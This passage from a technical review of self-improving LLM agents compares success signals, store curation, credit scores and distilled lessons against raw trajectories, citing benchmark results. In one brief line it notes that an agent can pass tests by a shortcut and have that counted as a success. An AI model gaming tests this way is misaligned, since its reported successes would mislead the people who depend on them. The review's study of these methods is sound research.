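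Another way to use failures is to turn them into warnings. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReasoningBank* that agents that keep only their successes will repeat past errors, so their system also writes lessons from failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such warnings in *MemGuard*. Their system stores short lessons instead of full trajectories and presents those from failures as things to check, such as whether a table row is the right one before editing it. Without these warnings, success fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points on four benchmarks of terminal, programming and web tasks, and the agent needed more steps. Admitting lessons without first checking the attempts behind them lowered success by 2.7 to 5.6 points, so in that system at least, keeping bad experience out mattered more than learning from failures.

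### Comparing success signals

A success signal can come from the environment, from a compiler or a set of tests, from another model, or from the agent itself. Two benchmarks evaluate several of these signals. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones and compared the labels with model judges' verdicts. *S³Gym* (2026) has agents score their own actions in seven text-based games and compares the scores with rewards that the agents can't see.

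| Signal | Agreement with the reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check of the environment | 94.6% on a subset of the phone tasks | Someone has to write a check for each task |
| Compiler or tests | Depends on what the tests cover | Someone has to write the tests, which are then cheap to run |
| Model judge | 76–91% on the phone tasks | 3,500 to 21,900 tokens per attempt for three methods with GPT-5-mini |
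| Agent's own score for each action | 50–88% across the seven games | Almost nothing |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the phone figures cover whole attempts, while the game figures cover single actions. Human judgment is also an imperfect reference. Two annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of the phone attempts on average and settled their differences by discussion.

Compilers and tests are attractive because they run automatically and give the same result every time. But a compiler only shows that a program is valid, and tests only cover the cases someone thought of. An agent can also pass them by a shortcut, which the store would then keep as a success.

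For model judges, the type of error matters as well as the overall accuracy. Rejecting a success keeps one good example out of the store, but accepting a failure adds a bad example that the agent may copy many times. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, most of these errors were rejected successes (30 of 48), while with an open Qwen model, nearly all were accepted failures (71 of 78). The Qwen judges often overlooked a condition in the task, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one, or accepted partly finished work.

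Combining several judges lets a designer choose how to balance accepting failures against rejecting successes. When at least three of six judges had to accept an attempt, 90.0% of the accepted attempts were real successes, and 93.3% of all successes were accepted. When at least five had to accept it, these figures were 95.1% and 67.4%. The stricter threshold halves the share of bad records but rejects about another quarter of all successes. It is probably the better choice for a store if training tasks are plentiful, although the extra rejections could fall mostly on unusual or difficult tasks.

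Wang, Gu and colleagues also used some of these signals to fine-tune an agent. It reached 54.6% on the easier phone tasks when the rule-based check supplied the rewards, and between 39.9% and 45.4% with three model judges. The more accurate signals produced better agents, but this was reinforcement learning, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to a store.

A model judge can use evidence from tests without access to the official answer. The judge in *MemGuard* is given only information the agent could see, including error messages, public test results and confirmations on web pages. It rates the attempt from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and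 on failures) at 88.1% in about 52,000 decisions on whether the agent had completed the task. It accepted 9.3% of the failures. By the formula at the start of this section, even this judge would leave many bad records in the store of an agent that usually fails.

Agents can still improve when the judge is imperfect. *ReasoningBank* starts with an empty store and uses a model to label each attempt as a success or failure. It raised the success rate of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

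Self-judgement is the easiest signal in the table to obtain and the least reliable. In the chess-based game in *S³Gym*, which asks for the exact positions of pieces, the agents' own scores agreed with the hidden reward only 49.6% of the time on whether an action had earned anything. In 36.5% of cases, an agent credited itself for an action that had earned nothing. Agreement was 82–88% in five other games, but this overstates how well the agents judged their actions, because many actions earned nothing and were easy to score correctly.

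*S³Gym* also tested whether better self-judgement led to more improvement at the next evaluation, and found a correlation of −0.01. This doesn't show that the success signal is unimportant, because each evaluation consisted of only three games, which made the measured improvement very noisy. In one of the two conditions, the agents also kept their raw history with the scores attached, so a wrong score didn't decide what entered the store. The result does suggest that an agent must be able to apply a good action in a new situation as well as recognize it.

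In a robotics experiment, *From Language to Action* (2026), an agent saved its attempts and labelled each by whether it judged the attempt successful. The effect on later success was inconclusive and varied between models and tasks, and the researchers suspect that wrong labels were the reason. The model sometimes judged a task complete before starting it.

### How much human supervision remains

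Sarukkai and colleagues describe their agents as improving "without human intervention". This is accurate for the training run, in which nobody grades, corrects or selects trajectories, but people supplied a lot beforehand.

The researchers took the 18 seed examples for ALFWorld, three for each of its six task types, from Zhao and colleagues' work on ExpeL. They wrote 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft. The prompts for these two environments also described the possible actions, and the InterCode-SQL prompt told the agent how to submit an answer and to follow the examples exactly.

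People also supplied the training tasks, which were similar to the test tasks and mostly within the agent's ability. An agent that had to find its own practice tasks would also have to choose ones that are useful and neither too easy nor too hard.

The most valuable contribution was an environment that reports whether an attempt succeeded. InterCode-SQL does this reliably by checking each attempt against a reference answer. The agent never sees these answers, but a set of 800 questions with correct answers would normally count as supervised training data. Sarukkai and colleagues excluded question-answering tasks, partly because the results would have depended on how well the model could evaluate itself. Their experiments therefore show what an agent can do with a nearly perfect success signal, but not how much of the gain would remain with a weaker one.

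Outside a benchmark, someone has to create these conditions first. *S³Gym* describes this as the work of engineers who adapt a general-purpose model to a customer's needs. They turn a vague request into a definite goal, build tests or other feedback, and set up the tools and the program in which the agent runs. They do most of this once for each kind of task rather than for each attempt, so the human effort per trajectory can become very small in a large training run.

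Sarukkai and colleagues tested whether Traj-Bootstrap needs its seed examples, which look like the easiest of these inputs to remove. In Wordcraft, they compared the usual version, which starts with a handful of human examples, with one that started with an empty store. The agent without seed examples still improved as it collected its own successes, but after 4,000 training tasks it had not reached the success rate of the agent that started with them.

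Sarukkai and colleagues suggest that the human examples shaped how the agent reasoned and acted from the start, and so influenced the trajectories it collected. Without human examples, an agent may be more likely to settle early on a roundabout method and keep copying it.

Starting without examples is also relatively easy in Wordcraft, because the tasks are short and the prompt includes an instruction to name two items to combine. The ALFWorld prompt did not describe the commands, so an agent with an empty store would have had to guess them. A short description could probably solve that problem, but a person would still have to write it.

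## Selecting the most useful trajectories

Some poor examples enter the store even when the success signal is perfect, such as the knife run, in which the agent left cabinets and drawers unopened. Luck early in training can also leave one store worse than another. Sarukkai and colleagues try to correct for these problems by comparing entire stores and by scoring individual trajectories.

### Copying the best store

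In store-level curation, five agents work through the training tasks in parallel, each with its own store. After 10 tasks, the harness replaces the worst-performing store with a copy of the best one. It repeats this after 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and so on. The two agents that now start from the same store soon diverge because they collect different successful trajectories. The idea comes from population-based training, which periodically overwrites the weakest of several neural networks with a copy of the strongest.

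Over the 3,500 training tasks in ALFWorld, this schedule gives nine replacements, four of them within the first 100 tasks. The early replacements rest on little evidence. Suppose the harness ranks stores by their success on the latest batch of tasks. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points over a batch of 10, compared with about 1 point over a batch of 1,280. The first store replaced may therefore be no worse than the one that replaces it. The main harm is reduced variety, since two of the five agents then share the same early trajectories.

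Sarukkai and Zhang write that examples should be diverse and complementary as well as successful. Comparing whole stores helps with this more than scoring trajectories separately, because a store's overall success rate reflects how well its contents work together. But the harness copies everything in the winning store, including its bad examples.

### Scoring individual trajectories

Trajectory-level curation keeps a record of what happens each time the agent uses a trajectory as an example. The score is

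Q = Σ_i o_i f_i / Σ_i f_i,

where o_i is the outcome of task i (1 or 0) and f_i is the number of times the harness retrieved the trajectory during that task. The sums run over all tasks in which the harness retrieved it. Sarukkai and colleagues require at least three such tasks before they use the score.

Suppose the harness retrieved two trajectories, A and B, in the same three tasks.

| Task | Outcome | Retrievals of A | Retrievals of B |
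|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

For A, Q = (4 + 0 + 5) / 10 = 0.9. For B, Q = (2 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.4. Without the weights, both would score 2/3. With them, a task's outcome affects a trajectory's score more if the trajectory was in the prompt for much of the task than if it appeared briefly.

They also introduce a bias, because failed attempts tend to be longer. In ALFWorld, a failing agent usually runs to the 30-step limit, which involves 32 retrievals, while a 16-step success involves 18. A trajectory retrieved every time in one such success and one such failure would score 18/50 = 0.36, even though half of the tasks succeeded. The bias lowers scores generally, so it matters less for ranking trajectories than for applying a fixed cutoff.

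Three tasks are also a very small sample. If the agent succeeds in 60% of the tasks where it uses a certain trajectory, that trajectory still has a 22% chance of a perfect score after its first three tasks. In a store with thousands of trajectories, many of the highest scores will be due to luck. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes a nearly identical score but keeps the weighted counts of successes and failures separately, so that a record of 8 successes and 2 failures doesn't look as reliable as one of 80 and 20.

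### Gains and cost in ALFWorld

With both kinds of curation, the agent solved 93% of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks, compared with 89% for the plain method. This is about a third fewer failures, but only five or six more tasks solved.

Curation did not help early in training. After 100 training tasks, the agent with both kinds of curation solved 81% of test tasks, while the agent without curation solved 84%. The difference is about four tasks and could be due to chance. But the result is plausible, because by then the harness has made four replacements based on little evidence and has retrieved few trajectories often enough to score them reliably.

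Running five agents in parallel also takes five times as many training attempts, which in ALFWorld means 17,500 instead of 3,500. By comparison, the plain method's first 100 attempts raised success from 73% to 84%. Curation therefore makes most sense once an agent has collected a large store of trajectories, or when it will use the store so often that a gain of a few percentage points justifies the extra attempts. Each new task requires the same amount of computation as before, because the finished agent retrieves from a single store.

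Someone who can do five runs might get part of the gain more simply by growing five independent stores, testing them on a separate set of tasks, and keeping the best one. This is a useful baseline for any curation method because it uses the same number of training attempts without copying stores or scoring trajectories.

### Why a high score doesn't prove that a trajectory helps

Q measures how often the agent succeeds when it uses a trajectory, but not whether the trajectory caused the success. Suppose one trajectory shows how to put an object on a table, and the agent solves 95% of such tasks with or without it. Another shows how to heat an object and raises success on heating tasks from 20% to 50%. If we ignore the weights, Q would be about 0.95 for the first trajectory and 0.50 for the second, although only the second helps the agent.

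Simsek states that this kind of score measures association, not cause, and tested it in a simulation with 100 stored items of known usefulness. The agent retrieved eight items at random in each episode. After 10,000 episodes, the rank correlation between score and true usefulness was 0.89. When task difficulty also affected the results, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so the score tended to rank the more useful items lower. Using only the hard tasks raised it to 0.14. A harness can reduce the problem by comparing trajectories only within the same type of task, for example one heating trajectory with another, but those tasks can still differ in difficulty.

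A trajectory can also get credit that belongs to the other examples in the prompt. Traj-Bootstrap puts six or ten examples into each prompt, and they all share the same outcome. In another of Simsek's experiments, which used real text and the same family of embedding model as Sarukkai and colleagues, useless items got good scores when they often appeared with useful ones. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own score, which is the average reward when the agent retrieves an item.

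More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proved that if an agent retrieves exactly k items in every task, no number of tasks is enough to determine the value of any single item. In the simplest version, the expected outcome is a baseline plus the values of the retrieved items:

E[outcome] = b + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k.

Adding 0.1 to every item's value and subtracting 0.1k from the baseline b leaves all the predictions unchanged. The records are therefore equally consistent with a store full of helpful items and with a store full of useless items used by a more capable agent.

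The shift changes every value by the same amount, so the records can still show that one trajectory is better than another, which is enough for curation to choose between them. They can't show whether the agent would do better with neither. If the harness always retrieves two trajectories together, even the difference between their values is unknown. The proof may not apply strictly to Traj-Bootstrap, because its harness retrieves again at every step, so the number of different trajectories that the agent sees can vary from task to task.

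To remedy this, Behnam varies the number of retrieved items and reserves some places for relevant items that the agent has rarely used. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, this raised the share of items whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7% when all questions drew on one store. The changes lowered accuracy by 2.6 points there but raised it by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. A harness could make these changes during training, when a few extra failures matter little, and then return to normal retrieval.

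### Testing a trajectory's effect directly

The most direct way to find out whether an example helps is to run the same task with and without it. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, did this with 60 records of web pages an agent had visited. A model answered each question twice, once with the record in the prompt and once without it, and the filler text was the same both times. Adding the record raised the average reward by 0.33 more for questions whose answer was in the record than for similar questions whose answer was not (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46).

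The same record helped with one question and not with another, so any single score for it is an average over the tasks that happened to come up. Moving the record to a different place in the prompt changed 10% of the verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or done nothing. Yang and colleagues found that adding records had no measurable effect on two coding benchmarks. But these were all tests with single answers, and trajectories that show an agent how to act could have different effects.

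Redundancy complicates such tests. If two trajectories both show how to use the microwave, removing either one has no effect, and a harness that relied on this test might delete both. *MemCredit* (2026) avoids this by adding an item to various sets of other items and measuring the change each time:

Δ_i(S) = V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S),

where V is the measured outcome and S is the set of items already in the prompt. The microwave example would then get credit when S contains nothing about microwaves and little or none when it does.

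Testing each of the 3,115 trajectories in an ALFWorld store on three tasks, with and without that trajectory, would take 18,690 attempts, slightly more than the 17,500 used to grow five stores. Three pairs of attempts would still give little evidence of a single trajectory's effect, because the agent's results vary. Running paired tests only on the trajectories with the most extreme Q scores would take fewer attempts.

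### Learning values during use

Another approach is to keep everything in the store and let past results influence what the agent retrieves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe a system of this kind. For each new task, it first selects the stored items whose tasks are similar enough, up to five in ALFWorld. It then ranks these by

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q,

after putting both quantities on the same scale, and adds the top three to the prompt. When the task ends with reward r, the system updates the Q of each item it used:

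Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old).

This Q differs from the score in trajectory-level curation because the latest result always counts for a fixed share, which is 30% at MemRL's setting of α = 0.3. An item that starts at 0 and leads to three successes with reward 1 moves to 0.30, then 0.51, then about 0.66. The fixed share means the value can adapt when an item stops being useful, but it also limits precision. By Zhang and colleagues' variance formula, the value is about as noisy as an average of the last six results, even after hundreds of uses.

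In Zhang and colleagues' tests on operating-system tasks, combining similarity and value worked better than using either alone, and equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best. Improvement leveled off early with similarity alone, and results became unstable with value alone. The learned values correlated strongly with success (0.86), but easy tasks would produce such a correlation even if the items made no difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their updates do not separate the contributions of items used together.

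With GPT-5-mini, MemRL solved 97.9% of 140 held-out ALFWorld tasks, four tasks more than retrieval by similarity alone (95.0%). Without a store, the agent solved 83.6%. Across four sets of held-out tasks, MemRL averaged 79.4% and retrieval by similarity alone averaged 76.5%.

The one rough comparison available favors the curated version of Traj-Bootstrap over MemRL. With GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld, MemRL raised success on held-out tasks from 31.4% to 45.7%, while the agent that Sarukkai and colleagues built on the same model solved 73% with only its human-written examples. The two teams used different prompts and test tasks, and MemRL stores summaries that a model writes, so the difference reflects the agents more than how they select examples. MemRL also uses more training attempts. Its ten passes over the ALFWorld training tasks come to about 35,500 attempts, twice as many as growing five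 stores with Traj-Bootstrap.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, offers a more careful test, comparing several systems on five benchmarks that cover operating-system tasks, coding, function calls, data science and office workflows. The table shows average success rates on tasks the systems practiced repeatedly and on held-out tasks. MemP stores summarized procedures, as MemRL does, but doesn't learn values for them.

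| System | Practiced tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| MemP | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| MemRL | 67.3% | 53.2% |
| MemQ | 71.5% | 56.2% |

MemRL beat plain retrieval by 10 points on tasks it had practiced but by less than 2 points on new ones, where it did no better than MemP. On data-science tasks, it did slightly worse than an agent with no store. This is probably because MemRL learns which stored items suit particular tasks, and much of that knowledge doesn't help when the tasks change.

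MemQ did better on both. It records which items the agent was using when it created each new item, and passes some of the credit for a success back along this chain. An item d links back gets a share of (γλ)^d, where γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1 (this λ is unrelated to the one in MemRL's ranking). An early trajectory can therefore get credit for later ones it made possible, even after the harness has stopped retrieving it. When Liao and colleagues stopped passing credit back, success on held-out coding tasks fell by 8.6 points. However, MemQ still assigns credit based on what the agent retrieved, so an item can get credit for a success it did not contribute to.

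Learned values are less reliable in large stores because the same number of results is spread over more items. *RoMeRL* (2026) tested a version of MemRL that keeps at most four items per task and preferentially drops those with the fewest updates, so that the remaining items get more feedback. RoMeRL's own method, which organizes the values differently, outperformed this version, so its advantage doesn't come only from a smaller store.

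*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, found that MemRL's benefit depends heavily on the environment. It gave agents up to ten recorded attempts to learn from and measured their progress in a new one. In ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1, average progress was 64.8% for MemRL and 50.6% for retrieval by similarity. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the lead shrank to 3 points, and in the five other environments MemRL was at most 1 point ahead and in one case 3 points behind. Ten attempts are too few to learn reliable values, so the large gain with GPT-4.1 may come more from what MemRL writes into its store than from how it ranks the contents.

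## Choosing between whole trajectories and distilled lessons

Traj-Bootstrap stores each successful attempt in full. Other systems, including MemRL and MemGuard, store distilled lessons, which are rules, summaries or procedures that a model writes from trajectories. For example, a model given the knife run could write "wash an object at the sink before putting it down" and "open closed cabinets and drawers when searching". The second lesson would correct a habit that an agent might copy from the full run.

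A lesson also leaves out detail, such as the exact wording of the commands, and the model that writes it has to guess how far the experience generalizes. If the model concluded from the knife run that knives are always on countertops, later agents using the lesson would look in the wrong places. A designer can keep the trajectories, the lessons, or both.

### How three systems write lessons

ExpeL keeps both whole trajectories and distilled rules, and it puts the full list of rules into every prompt. GPT-4 writes the rules after the agent has finished the training tasks. It reads the current list along with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or several successes at different tasks. It can then add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a score of 2. Upvotes and edits raise the score by 1, downvotes lower it by 1, and the system deletes any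 rule that reaches 0.

One rule for ALFWorld was to consider an object's nature and typical usage when searching for it. With this rule, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, while the plain ReAct agent tried drawers, countertops and cabinets and ran out of time.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores workflows for using websites. Each workflow covers a common subtask, such as searching for a product, and has a short description and a series of steps. Each step describes the page, gives the reasoning and names the action. The model that writes the workflow replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, and if so, the system adds new workflows to the prompt for that website. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, "find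 a place by its name" became the first part of "get the zip code of a place".

In ReasoningBank, a model writes several items about each attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The items describe strategies from successful attempts and pitfalls from failed ones. For a new task, the harness retrieves the items from the most similar past tasks. To keep the rest of the system simple, Ouyang and colleagues had it add new items without merging or deleting old ones.

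### The case for lessons

Ouyang and colleagues compared three kinds of store on WebArena's web tasks. Synapse is an earlier system that retrieves whole trajectories. The table shows the success rates.

| Backbone | No store | Whole trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
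| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Whole trajectories added only one or two points, while ReasoningBank added five to eight. ReasoningBank also shortened attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash from an average of 9.7 steps to 8.3.

Part of the advantage came from lessons drawn from failures. On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding failures to the other two stores raised Synapse only slightly, from 40.6% to 41.7%, and lowered the workflows from 44.4% to 42.2%. Errors in the success signal also seem to do little harm when the agent stores lessons. The model that judged the shopping attempts was right only 72.7% of the time, and when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. One possible reason is that advice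 drawn from a mislabelled attempt can still be sensible, whereas a failed trajectory in the prompt gives the agent a failed approach to copy.

A model can also draw a lesson from a success that took too many steps. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that empties a shopping cart one item at a time. Their system would write a tip to use the single command that empties the cart. It also writes tips from clean successes and from errors the agent recovered from, and links every tip to its source trajectory. On held-out AppWorld tasks, the share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant of the task rose by up to 14.3 percentage points with the tips.

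Lessons may also carry over better to unfamiliar data. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) used Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps. Their agent collected lessons in eight copies of the phone and was then tested in two others, which had the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. GPT-5-mini succeeded 48.3% of the time without a store, 46.4% with whole trajectories as examples, 50.9% with ExpeL and 56.1% with Allard and colleagues' lessons. They report that lessons still outperformed trajectories when both took up the same space in the prompt. However, the 56.1% score relied on the stronger GPT-5.2 to choose which lessons to retrieve, and it fell to 53.3% with an ordinary embedding model.

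The results for workflows suggest that distillation isn't always the source of the gain. In WebArena, Wang, Mao and colleagues' GPT-4 agent solved 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human knowledge of the sites. When they replaced the model that wrote the workflows with a simple procedure that only removed duplicate trajectories and invalid actions, the agent solved 35.6%. Relevant experience seems to have helped about equally in either form there. On Mind2Web, the agent did somewhat better with the model-written workflows, getting 45.1% of steps right instead of 43.4%.

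These studies show that lessons can work better than whole trajectories as examples, but none of them tested lessons against Traj-Bootstrap, which shows the agent short excerpts and changes them at every step. Better retrieval of trajectories might narrow the gap.

### Four kinds of store over ten rounds

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran a longer comparison and found the opposite order. They tested agents built on three open models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, the simulated shop that Sarukkai and colleagues had left out because of its faulty tasks. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its store, which the researchers then froze to test the agent on held-out tasks (134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld). They ran the whole experiment with three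 random seeds.

One study compared a store of trajectories, a store of lessons, a store of both, and a design called Anti-Persistence. Anti-Persistence stores successful and failed trajectories with their outcomes, but no lessons. For each new task, the harness retrieves trajectories and either shows them to the agent unchanged or has the model write action patterns from successes, a plan from successes, or warnings from failures. It discards whatever the model wrote when the task ends.

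To choose among the four options, the harness looks up how each one did on similar past tasks and calculates

score = r + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of past tasks it looked up and n is how many of them used the option. The term r is the option's average result on those tasks, minus a small charge if the option needed an extra call to the model. Similar and recent tasks count for more in this average. The second term, whose size depends on the constant c, favors options that the harness has rarely tried.

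Wang, Panaganti and Zhou illustrate this with a constructed example in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The harness looks up ten past tasks, and c is 0.5. Two of the ten used warnings, with r = 0.65, so warnings score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. The other options score 0.84 (a plan), 0.64 (unchanged trajectories) and 0.48 (action patterns). Because warnings score highest, the model reads three failed attempts at similar tasks and writes three warnings, including one against heating an object before picking it up.

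The table shows success on held-out tasks after the tenth round. "No store" is a plain ReAct agent.

| Backbone and environment | No store | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Temporary lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
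| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

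Stored lessons did worse than trajectories in seven of the nine settings, and did better by about a point or less in the other two. Adding lessons to a store of trajectories also lowered success in seven settings. Both exceptions were with Gemma, which was the strongest of the three models when run without a store.

Temporary lessons had the highest average and didn't need more calls to the model. The agent reportedly averaged 9.3 calls per task, including those that wrote the lessons, compared with 9.5 for the store of trajectories. But fewer calls aren't always better. With both kinds of memory, Llama made only about one call per task in ScienceWorld and solved 7.2% of the tasks, probably because it gave up early.

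The lead over plain trajectories depends partly on the settings. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran eight further tests with Qwen, changing one setting at a time, such as the number of trajectories the harness retrieves. Success in ALFWorld ranged from 86.0% to 92.0%, still above the 84.4% for plain trajectories. In WebShop it ranged from 44.7% to 50.0%, below the plain-trajectory result of 50.7%. The ALFWorld advantage therefore seems robust to these changes, while the WebShop advantage may be due to a favorable choice of settings.

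### How a wrong rule can reproduce itself

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose that stored lessons can do lasting harm through a mechanism they call error reproduction. Suppose the store contains the rule that knives are always on countertops. Agents that follow it search only countertops, so the knife is on a countertop in every trajectory where they succeed. A model that later reads these trajectories is likely to write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the trajectories it influenced are still in the store.

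They break down the probability of this happening when a model writes one new lesson:

P = q · α · η.

Here q is the probability that the model reads trajectories in which the agent had a bad lesson in its prompt, α is the probability that the new lesson is then also bad, and η is the probability that this bad lesson then enters the store. With q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, 18% of new lessons would meet all three conditions. A check on new lessons lowers η, and excluding the affected trajectories lowers q. Anti-Persistence sets η to zero because no lesson enters the store. But a temporary lesson can still influence a trajectory and so affect later lessons. The formula covers a single step and doesn't imply that errors must accumulate.

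The most direct evidence against keeping lessons comes from an experiment in which the agent wrote lessons for each task as before but stored them for later tasks. Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% in ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% in WebShop. Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7% in ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, Llama did slightly worse with stored lessons than with no store. Qwen still did better in ALFWorld than it had with plain trajectories, so most of its gain must have come from how the harness chose and wrote the lessons.

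Keeping lessons hurt performance in this experiment, but the cause could be simpler than error reproduction. An old lesson can do harm just because the harness retrieves it for a task it doesn't fit. To look for error reproduction itself, the researchers flagged each lesson whose retrieval was associated with a success rate at least five percentage points lower on held-out tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But related lessons about a difficult type of task would show the same pattern even if they were all correct.

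Two smaller experiments tested the content of lessons. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen solved 23% without lessons, 40% with correct lessons written by GPT-5.5, and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, a drop of only about one task. In WebShop, having GPT-5.5 check each new lesson before it entered the store raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding these approved lessons to the Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson that passes a check when it is written may still not suit later tasks.

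Pruning didn't solve the problem either. AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the lessons with the worst record, averaged 46.7% over the nine settings, compared with 49.0% for the plain store of lessons. But AutoRefine also writes and retrieves lessons differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

### When lessons beat raw records

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports results that favor lessons. The benchmark gives an agent more tools over several stages, as might happen in a company's software. At each stage, the agent learns from one set of tasks and then attempts held-out ones. The table shows the results for GPT-5 on 454 tasks in business software and 63 tasks across a wide range of other programs. MemToolAgent turns each past attempt into a short reflection on what the agent did and what to do next time.

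| Store | Business tasks | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 12.2% |
| Raw trajectories | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 36.9% | 11.1% |
| MemToolAgent | 38.6% | 10.1% |

Both kinds of lessons did better than raw trajectories in each column. On the other software, however, no store was better than having none.

The raw store in this comparison kept every attempt in full, including failures, so the test doesn't show how lessons would compare with short excerpts from the most relevant successes. Keeping only the successes raised the store's result on the business tasks from 33.0% to 34.4%, as did keeping only the failures. The underlying model may also explain part of the difference from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's results, since GPT-5 is probably better at writing and applying lessons than the open models they used.

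Lessons did not outperform trajectories in two other comparisons. When the benchmark expanded a library of written procedures instead of the set of tools, raw trajectories scored 21.6% on business tasks and ReasoningBank 20.9%, a difference of one task. In teams of several agents, Ke and colleagues found that concrete successful trajectories were safer and more useful than abstract summaries. In one team, trajectories helped the agents choose the right tools, while summaries led to more exploration and redundant calls.

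Lessons didn't always save computation either. On the business tasks, the agent used 151 million tokens in total with ReasoningBank and 125 million with raw trajectories. On the other software, it used 107 million with ReasoningBank and 184 million with raw trajectories. Adding detail to the lessons could also lower the success rate. When Ke and colleagues added descriptions of the tools to ReasoningBank's items, success on the business tasks fell from 36.9% to 30.3%, about the same as without a store.

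### How many lessons a model can use

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe what they learned from building lessons into IBM's products. After each task, their system writes one to three short lessons. It then merges lessons that give the same advice and records how many went into each merged lesson. The same model runs the agent, writes the lessons and merges them.

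In AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved steadily as the prompt included more of its lessons. It solved 79.8% of 168 test tasks with no lessons, 82.7% with 12, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The 12 were a condensed set from the first version of the system, which was designed to produce a few highly relevant rules. They read well but left out most of what was useful. Of the full 191, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the condensed set lacked these specific, one-off lessons.

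The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with a selection of lessons. It solved 39.9% of tasks without lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with about 29 that the harness chose for each task. The last two results differ by about seven tasks. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise, because roughly 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome in repeated runs of the same DeepSeek setup. They also used the test results to choose the best number of lessons, and the evidence for this pattern comes from a single weak model.

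Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's results for ExpeL, which puts all of its rules into every prompt, support the same conclusion. In ALFWorld, ExpeL raised Qwen's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma's from 72.7% to 96.7%, but lowered Llama's from 29.3% to 7.2%. A strong model may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply, but it won't necessarily improve. GLM-5 solved 87.5% of the AppWorld tasks both with and without its lessons.

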